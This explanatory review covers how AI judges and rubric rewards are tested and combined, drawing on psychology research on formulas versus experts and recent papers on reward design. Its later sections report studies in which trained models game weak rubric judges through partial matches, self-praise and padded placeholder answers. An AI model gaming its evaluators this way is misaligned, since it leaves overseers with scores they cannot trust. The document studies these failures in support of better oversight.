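Developers often test an AI judge by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of two answers or altering the formatting, and checking that the verdict stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that this is only half of a proper test. A judge that gave the same verdict every time would pass, so developers must also check that the verdict changes when something important does.

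They write the two halves as probabilities. If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on a text *x*, and *T*(*x*) is an edited version of that text, then

*S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*T*(*x*))] for edits that should leave the verdict alone, and

*R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*T*(*x*))] for edits that should change it.

The stuck thermometer has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have the reverse. Neither number can be inferred from the other, so making a judge more consistent need not make it more sensitive to what matters.

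Chen and colleagues applied this to one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, the original claim might be that a method may improve predictions in one river basin. The verdict should change if an edit extends the claim to all basins or replaces "may improve" with "substantially and consistently improves", but not if it only changes the tone. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach.

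Seven AI judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when the edit was irrelevant, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when the edit changed the correct verdict. All seven were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more confident, by an average of 12 percentage points. An AI system trained against such judges could learn to state its findings more firmly than the evidence allows, and the judges would often not penalize it.

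These results concern a single criterion and very small edits, some of which a careful person might also overlook. But they show why consistent verdicts are weak evidence that a judge is right. One of these judges could give the same verdict almost every time a developer ran it and still miss two thirds of the changes that matter.

Checking an AI judge against human verdicts helps only if those verdicts depend on the quality in question. Chen and colleagues tested five public collections of judgements with a simple program that used only surface features of the text. It reproduced between 55% and 67% of the judgements, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. An AI judge that matched two thirds of the human votes in such a collection might therefore be responding to the content of the answers or only to their surface features.

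## Experiments comparing scoring by parts with scoring as a whole

People and AI judges often combine criterion scores unevenly, so an institution might get better verdicts by collecting the scores and combining them with a formula. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since the 1950s, mostly in settings where they could later find out which was right.

### Simple sums against experts

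*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example from the University of Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. A few years after admission, faculty members rated 111 students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. Dawes also reports results for a weighted sum of three facts from the application: test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. With weights fitted to some students and tested on others, the correlation was 0.38. When Dawes put the three on a common scale and added them with equal weights, it was 0.48.

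The committee's figure is rough. It comes from only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. The committee had also presumably rejected the applicants it rated lowest, so its ratings of the rest varied less.

Another of Dawes's examples is a more direct comparison, because the same doctors both coded the features and gave the overall ratings. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features in each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features did. The weights were derived from the survival times, an advantage the doctors didn't have. Still, the doctors had evidently coded useful information that they failed to use in their overall ratings. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look for and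 coding it, but bad at combining the information.

Equal weights do well partly because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitted weights start to beat equal ones only with 15 or 20 observations for each cue. For a form with three criteria, like ICLR's, that would mean 45 to 60 reviews from one person, far more than a typical reviewer writes. Equal weights also lose little accuracy when the cues tend to rise and fall together.

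The method needs cues whose direction is known, meaning that a higher score on each one should go with a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Kitch and Shah place much the same condition on a mapping. People have to supply this knowledge. For example, the doctors could not have used a formula to decide which features of a biopsy to code.

### Why consistency helps

A formula can beat an expert even if it copies the expert's weights. Researchers ask someone to judge many cases, find the weighted sum that best reproduces those judgements, and then use the sum in the person's place. In one study that Dawes describes, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each. Every judge predicted less accurately than the formula built from their own predictions. In another study, 26 of 29 clinical psychologists did worse than their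 formulas at using a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis.

Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their formulas about 72%. But the financial ratios they used had very skewed distributions, and after another researcher rescaled the ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

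The usual explanation is that the formula keeps a person's general policy and drops whatever else affected a particular judgement, such as the previous case or a bad mood. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, describe this with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. In its standard form,

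*r* = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²),

where

- *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the outcome,
- *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome,
- *R*ₛ is how closely the judge's verdicts follow a weighted sum of the cues,
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums, and
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, which measures any insight the judge has beyond a weighted sum of the cues.

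Suppose *R*ₑ is 0.5, the judge's weights are nearly right (*G* = 0.9), she applies them unevenly (*R*ₛ = 0.7), and she has no further insight (*C* = 0). Her verdicts then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.32, with the outcome. A formula that applied her own weights every time would reach 0.45. If her further insight gave her a *C* of 0.2, she would reach 0.44, nearly matching the formula. With a *C* of 0.3 she would reach 0.50, so replacing her with the formula would be a mistake.

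Inconsistency is therefore harmless if it comes from good reasons to treat a case differently. But Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which *C* is usually zero or very small, so most exceptions people make seem to be errors. Schematic adherence, the measure for AI judges, is roughly the square of *R*ₛ, and neither measure distinguishes good exceptions from bad ones.

### Hiring and admissions

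Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which researchers had predicted success at work or in education both by formula and by expert judgement. The experts could combine the information however they liked, alone or in a meeting. For job performance, the correlation between prediction and outcome was more than 50% higher with formulas than with expert judgement, equivalent to an increase from 0.30 to above 0.45, for example. Formulas also did better at predicting other results, including promotion and grades, and they did so even against experts who knew the jobs and organisations in question.

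The comparison was fairly strict. Both methods had to predict the same outcome from the same information as far as possible, and Kuncel and colleagues almost never let a formula use information the experts hadn't seen. They also adjusted for the fact that fitted weights tend to predict better on the data used to fit them than on new data. One weakness is that many of the measures of job performance were supervisors' ratings. If supervisors are prejudiced and the test scores are biased in the same way, a formula may get credit for predicting the prejudice.

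The advantage is smaller in other fields. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate or, less often, the experts did better. A cheap formula that only matches an expert may still be worth using, but these results don't support expecting a large gain everywhere.

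All of these studies had an outcome to check judgments against, such as students' grades, employees' promotions or patients' survival. Peer review mostly has no such outcome, so nobody can calculate *r*, *R*ₑ or *C* for a reviewer.

Dawes considered decisions without a measurable outcome, such as predicting a student's fulfilment over a whole career, which nobody could assess for decades. He suggested that people can still add up the cues with equal weights if they know which ones matter and in which direction. Evidence from other fields makes this reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. Using the mapping that Noothigattu and colleagues learned from conference reviews requires a similar extrapolation. The mapping will make verdicts more consistent, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on how much insight reviewers add beyond their criterion scores.

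Review forms also differ from admissions files because a reviewer produces the criterion scores and the verdict together, whereas cues such as test scores exist before anyone judges the applicant. Adding up the reviewer's scores will therefore not remove a halo effect. The Hodgkin's study is the closer parallel because its judges also coded the cues themselves.

### Scoring the parts first and the whole last

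Many experts dislike having their judgment replaced by a sum of scores. The mediating assessments protocol leaves the final verdict to people but delays it until they have scored each criterion. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed it for large business decisions such as acquisitions, and published it in 2019 in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. A grant panel would use it roughly as follows.

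1. Before reading any proposals, the panel agrees on a short list of assessments that together cover what matters, with as little overlap as possible.
2. Members assess each one from the evidence that bears on it, without letting their view of one affect the next. Ideally, different people prepare different assessments.
3. They score by comparison with similar cases. A member might place a method in the top fifth of those the panel has funded before, which is easier to use consistently than "very good".
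4. At the meeting, the panel takes one assessment at a time. Members give a score privately, discuss the differences and score again.
5. When the panel has a complete profile of scores, and only then, members discuss the proposal as a whole and decide. They may use intuition at this point and do not have to follow a formula.

The delay is meant to keep an early impression from shaping later judgments. NIH's procedure shares several of these features, but its assigned reviewers have already formed a verdict before the meeting.

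The best-known evidence comes from Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers asked recruits factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving on to the next. At the end they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted later performance much better than the army's previous interviews had. The overall score predicted performance as well as the sum did, although interviewers' overall judgements had predicted it poorly under the old system.

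This suggests that intuition is more useful after a disciplined assessment of the parts. But the new interview differed from the old one in several ways, including the questions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. It also concerns one interviewer assessing one recruit. The full protocol, with a committee, private votes and comparisons with past cases, has much less direct support. The case for it rests mainly on evidence about its individual elements.

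### Structured forms at journals

Journals have tried a milder version, in which reviewers answer set questions and then make a recommendation as usual. In *Structured peer review*, Malički and Mehmani (2024) looked at 107 manuscripts from 23 Elsevier journals that had started asking reviewers nine questions, such as whether the statistics were appropriate and whether the data supported the conclusions. The two reviewers of a manuscript made the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 31% at the same journals between 2019 and 2021.

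That is a sizeable rise, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of different manuscripts, so something besides the questions may have changed. Most of the questions asked for written answers, and nobody combined the answers by formula. The study also measured agreement, which can increase even if decisions don't improve.

A randomised trial at a Spanish medical journal came closer to measuring quality. In *Effect of Using Reporting Guidelines During Peer Review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues gave some manuscripts an extra review based on a checklist of what a study should report. Those manuscripts improved slightly more by their final version, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance when the groups were compared as originally assigned. The trial tested the checklist and the additional reader together, and it measured how well authors reported their work. Neither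 study shows that a structured form leads journals to accept better papers.

### One criterion at a time, or all at once

AI judges are easier to experiment on because researchers can run the same judge on the same answer in two ways. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check medical and scientific answers against a rubric. In one version, the judge received one criterion per request. In the other, it received the whole list and gave a verdict on each criterion in a single reply. The study treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct.

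Judging the whole list of criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made repeated verdicts less consistent in seven. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, gave more generous verdicts throughout the list, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle. The verdicts of the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train two small models. Training on whole-list verdicts produced the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

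The benefit may fade as judges improve. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven collections with human judgements. They ran every judge both ways and reached the same main conclusions either way.

The judges resembled each other more than they resembled people. On essays by learners of English, the three judges matched the human score on only 14% to 30% of items when scoring one criterion at a time, while an individual human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. The judges also repeated the mistakes of Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns only probabilities. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected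 if their errors were independent. Splitting the rubric into separate requests can stop one criterion from influencing another, but it doesn't correct a standard that every judge applies too harshly.

In both of these experiments, the judge still gave a separate verdict on each criterion, so they test whether keeping the criteria apart helps but do not show whether a sum of the parts is better than a single overall score. A judge can also use written criteria without scoring them one by one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how toxic a sentence was on a scale from 1 to 7. Detailed instructions and examples cut the average deviation from human ratings from 0.21 points to 0.12. They made hardly any difference on the easier task of rating how positive or negative a sentence was.

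Delaying the verdict, as Kahneman and his co-authors recommend, doesn't always help an AI judge. In 12 of 16 settings, Zhang and colleagues trained the best model when the judge gave its verdict on a criterion before explaining it. They suggest that a weak judge may write a faulty explanation and then stick to it. The judges that Feuer and colleagues studied scored the criteria before giving a verdict, but their criterion scores were so alike that they provided few separate assessments on which to base the final verdict.

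### A sum or a single score as a training reward

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they need a single number, the reward, for each answer. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge gives each a reward, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting the reward from a rubric.

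They had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. In the first method, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the results:

reward = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the second method, the judge reads the same rubric, with the labels but no numbers, and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

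Adding up the weights can produce odd results. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, two important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 3.9. An answer that misses only the essential criterion gets 2.9 / 3.9, or 0.74. An answer that meets that criterion but misses one important and both optional criteria gets 2.6 / 3.9, or 0.67. A judge giving a single score could rank the second answer higher.

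Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The single score gave the best results overall, though they show its lead over the weighted sum only on a chart. They report a 31% improvement on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, but this is relative to a judge that gave a single score without a rubric. In a further test on 1,000 of these conversations, a model trained with the single score and a rubric reached 35.9%, compared with 23.9% without a rubric. Written criteria therefore helped a great deal, even without a formula to combine them.

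The exact weights seem to matter little, as Dawes would have expected. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a similar result for training AI agents to act safely. Fixed weights did as well as weights that the judge chose for each task, or up to 3 points better on safety, with almost no difference in usefulness.

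The form of the scores may matter more than the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 produced a better model than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the finer scores were not consistently more accurate. Yes-or-no verdicts often gave several answers the same reward, and a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all tie. The judge's probability of a "yes" is a less promising way to break ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which brings back the original problem.

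### Later comparisons

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, changing only how the reward combined the criteria. It measured coverage by the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. It measured appropriateness by the model's score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

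Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut the appropriateness of the model's advice from 54.1 to 26.0. Training on a single score from the whole rubric raised coverage more, to 34.9, and cut appropriateness less, to 36.7. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

A third option, between the other two, sorted the same criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, so it applied a floor rule within each group. Appropriateness reached 34.9 without any rewording and 36.8 when the groups were rewritten to include conditions for failing. The second result was about the same as with the single score.

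In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a larger medical model scored higher on two versions of HealthBench when trained with the weighted sum than with the single score, but its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, the single score was far ahead, and they chose it for their final model. They trained most versions only once, so small differences mean little, but the length-adjusted gap is large.

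In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) got better results from separate criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B on one criterion and then kept adding others, always giving the newest half the weight. In their full method, the judge also compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

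Most of the improvement in fiction came from the paired comparisons. Without them, adding criteria gradually gave a win rate of 55.7% over the untrained model, about the same as the 57.5% for a single score from the whole rubric. In health, adding criteria gradually clearly beat the single score even without paired comparisons. Motwani and colleagues think health differs from fiction because a judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects more objectively than whether a story has a good plot.

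They also trained models on one criterion alone. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. Even a criterion that is part of good writing can stop tracking overall quality when a model is trained on nothing else.

The table puts the comparisons side by side. The rows use different scales, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

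| Experiment | Measure | Criteria scored separately | Single score from whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Coverage | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Appropriateness | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Heo and colleagues | HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Heo and colleagues | HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| Heo and colleagues | HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
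| Heo and colleagues | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Improvement on HealthBench | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| Motwani and colleagues | Fiction, wins over untrained model | 55.7% | 57.5% |

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. HealthBench scores an answer by adding up the criteria it meets, which favors a model trained on a similar sum. Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, the weighted sum looked good until they adjusted for length, and Motwani and colleagues' result in health may partly reflect the same advantage. But length is not the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made answers 42% shorter by halving the length limit, and appropriateness under the weighted sum rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

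The lens model helps explain the rest of the conflict. A formula removes a judge's inconsistency, but also any insight the judge has beyond the criteria. In hiring and admissions, people were inconsistent and had almost no extra insight, so formulas did better. In the medical training experiments, the criteria left out something important. A typical rubric rewards an answer for each correct piece of advice but has no criterion that penalizes burying the urgent piece under twenty others. Adding up the criterion scores therefore misses this problem, which a judge who reads the whole answer can notice and mark down.

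Any omission in the criteria also does more harm as training goes on, because training changes a model's answers to raise its reward. Dawes's formulas did not have this problem, because a graduate applicant's grades are fixed before the committee adds them up.

The strength of the judge probably also matters. Small models do better with one narrow question at a time, and a weak judge's overall score may be too erratic to be useful. Separate criteria did best in the experiments of Motwani and colleagues, where the judge was the same 4-billion-parameter model that they were training. Heo and colleagues used a judge with 31 billion parameters and preferred its overall score. Two studies can't establish a pattern, especially when they differ in many other ways, but an effect of judge strength would fit what Zhang and colleagues found about small judges and long lists.

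*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that neither method worked well in science. The weighted sum lowered the model's appropriateness by 11.2 points, and a single score from the same rubric recovered at most 3.2 of them. The criteria required substantial reasoning, such as a particular derivation, and a judge verifying several of these at once may be no more reliable than a sum. Rewriting the criteria into groups, each with an explicit condition for failing, recovered 7.5 points.

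## Using criteria to oversee AI, and how they fail

In the medical experiments, a single overall score often worked better than criteria as a training reward, but overseers have other reasons to write criteria down. Criteria can split a hard verdict into questions that weaker or more specialised judges can answer. They also make the weights visible so that other people can dispute them, help overseers find unusual verdicts to review, and can show whether judges disagree about facts or about values. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

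### Splitting a hard verdict

OpenAI's early version of the idea, rule-based rewards, was a response to problems with human raters. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe raters who relied on their own preferences when the instructions were not specific enough. For conversations about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

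The researchers replaced the raters' overall judgement with yes-or-no statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward for a reply is then

*R* = *H* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ,

where *H* is the score from a separate model that judges only helpfulness, *φ*ᵢ is the grader's probability for statement *i* (or for a combination of statements), and *w*ᵢ is its weight.

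Mu and colleagues derived the weights from the rankings in OpenAI's written policy rather than choosing them directly. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the policy ranks a brief and polite refusal first, a preachy refusal next and a reply with forbidden content last. The team generated four replies of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better reply to a prompt scored at least a point more than each worse one. People labelled only 518 replies, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions.

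Human evaluators then compared three versions of the chatbot.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Acceptable requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Compared with human ratings, the rules led to slightly less safety but far fewer needless refusals. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights the two kinds of failure equally. An overseer who took the percentages at face value and considered one unsafe reply as bad as five needless refusals would prefer the chatbot trained on human ratings.

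Mu and colleagues observe that language models classify narrow statements more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy, but they give no figures for the comparison. They do show that a weak model can be unreliable even on narrow questions. Their smallest grader classified the statements correctly 44% of the time, and their largest 94%. The statements were also easy for a person to judge, such as whether a reply contains an apology, whereas part of a research proposal may be nearly as hard to judge as the whole.

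### HealthBench and its public weights

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the idea to medicine. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians were involved. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets.

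Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining why and 4 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. With the usual weighted sum, which Zhang and colleagues also use, a reply that calls for an ambulance, explains why and recommends the dose gets (10 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 0.40. A reply that only calls for an ambulance gets 0.50. A doctor who thinks the first reply deserves nothing can challenge the −8, which she couldn't do if she saw only an unexplained score of 4 out of 10.

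Published weights also let outsiders check a whole rubric for imbalances that they couldn't find in a judge that gives only overall scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had an AI model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or whether the reply avoids something held 8.6%. For HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

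A criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its published weight. Publishing the weights also doesn't get around Heesen's theorem, although a physician who gives one criterion 10 points and another 5 has made the comparison that Heesen doubted reviewers could make. There is little evidence on whether letting people see and dispute the weights leads to better ones.

To test the AI grader, OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians using macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met criteria and unmet ones. Physicians considered 77% of the criteria met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, while physicians compared with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader can therefore stand in for another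 physician reasonably well, but Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these results don't show how well it does when physicians disagree.

### Facts, values and missing information

HealthBench includes 60,896 judgements by physicians, usually two per case, of whether a reply met a particular criterion from a set of 34 widely used ones. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If they had instead judged at random, each marking criteria as met 77% of the time, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

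To find out why physicians disagreed, Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models label the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (about what a good reply ought to do). The models labeled about 70% as normative. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with more normative wording, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

Missing information mattered more, while medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference to how often the physicians disagreed. Physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The split rate was 28.0% where the conversation was ambiguous or left something out, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. An overseer who saw only overall scores might have blamed a difference in values and reopened the argument about weights, when a fuller description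 of the patient would have helped more. Some of the disagreements Baig and colleagues recorded had similar causes.

However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation, and much of the rest could be chance, since no physician judged the same case twice. The line between facts and values is also uncertain, since the share of criteria that the three models called normative ranged from 71% to 91%. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, which is discouraging for a plan to send each criterion to a specialist. But this was a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received.

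### Flagging unusual verdicts

In 2022, AAAI used criterion scores to flag 177 reviews whose verdicts were far from what the community mapping predicted. The same check could work on AI judges. An overseer would learn the mapping from the verdicts of trusted people, apply it to the AI judge's criterion scores, and send the case to a person if the AI's verdict was far from the predicted one. This would quickly flag a judge like GPT-4o, whose mapping is stable but unusual.

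No one knows how many flags would turn out to be mistakes, even for AAAI. The check would also miss any bias already in the criterion scores, as it would with human reviewers.

### When one low score should decide

An overseer who adds up criterion scores has to decide whether strengths can make up for a serious fault.

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Safety | Average | Lowest score |
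|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 | 7 |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins if the lowest score decides. B would also win with a weighted average if safety counted for more than two sevenths of the total (about 29%) instead of a quarter. But a weight that is high enough here may be too low for other answers. One with three 10s and the same 2 for safety would beat B unless safety counted for at least 37.5%.

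A floor rule is right when nothing else in the answer can make up for the fault. Clarity can't make up for recommending a fatal dose, for example, because it only makes the advice easier to follow. Mu and colleagues give a sample rule in which a refusal loses a point for each minor fault, such as a judgemental tone, but drops to the bottom of the scale if it contains forbidden content. The case for a floor is stronger when a replacement answer is easy to get, because rejecting the first one then loses little. The case is weaker when the fault is a matter of degree. Almost all medical advice carries some risk, so a high floor for safety would remove useful advice along with the dangerous kind. The chatbot OpenAI trained on human ratings gave no unsafe replies in the test, but it turned down 15% of the requests it should have answered.

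Floor rules also differ in how they treat scores above the floor. If the lowest score decides everything, an answer with 10, 10, 10 and 7 only ties with B, whose lowest score is also 7. A rule that requires at least 5 for safety and then averages the scores rejects A, but lets the other criteria separate the answers that pass.

Noise makes any floor more error-prone. Suppose the recorded safety scores scatter around the true ones with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An error of that size moves an equally weighted average by less than 0.4, but it can decide whether an answer passes a floor of 5. B, whose true safety score is 7, would fail about 9% of the time, and A, whose true score is 2, would pass about 2% of the time. Lowering the floor to 4 swaps the two rates. If all four criteria had floors at 5 and equally noisy scores, B would fail about 32% of the time.

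The 2% chance of passing matters because a model in training gets many attempts. If it wrote 16 answers like A to one question, at least one would pass about 31% of the time. A passing answer would have a recorded safety score of at least 5, and so an average of at least 8. It would beat a typical B, and training would make answers like it more common.

Averaging four independent safety scores would halve the scatter and cut B's failures to about 0.4%. An overseer with a fixed budget should therefore use any extra checks on the criterion with the floor. More scores won't help, however, if every judge misses the same danger.

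### Learning the wording of the rubric

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it in the kind of rubric training that Gunjal and colleagues had introduced. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or scientific questions, with one AI judge providing the rewards. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

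Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share of them that all three stronger models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

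Late in training with the weaker judge, most of the new credit was for criteria that, according to the panel, the answers did not meet. Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed a similar pattern. The medical model's score peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the gains with the stronger judge lasted. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge at much the same growing rate, so the problem was not limited to small models.

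The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of the criterion, such as naming a drug but not the required dose. In 35%, it credited something that was not stated in the answer, such as a claim it inferred from context. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the specific claim.

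A real judge has many weaknesses, which makes it hard to say which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one weakness at a time. They added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because ordinary training was making the feature more common anyway.

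On HealthBench, the bonus for self-praise did the most harm. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Real biases may be weaker than the planted ones, so the experiment is better evidence of how models exploit a judge than of how much damage to expect.

### Remedies for gaming

The obvious remedy is a stronger judge, but using one to grade every answer at every training step may cost too much. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cheap judge and changes the rubric instead. At each step it leaves out a random subset of the criteria, the same subset for all answers to a given question. A trick that satisfies one general criterion, such as "well-organized", therefore no longer earns a reward every time.

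GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge at 20 times the price, was used for occasional checks. Without dropout, the medical model's score from the training judge rose to 72% on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions all of them reached the length limit.

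The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the model with 8 billion parameters. "Late" means the average over the last 200 of 600 steps.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA (science), best | ResearchQA (science), late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

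Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The best scores hardly differed, particularly in medicine, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have done about as well with the full rubric. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, did worse still, scoring 27.0 in medicine late in training. Yang and colleagues suspect it concentrates the reward on the criteria the model is learning to game. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

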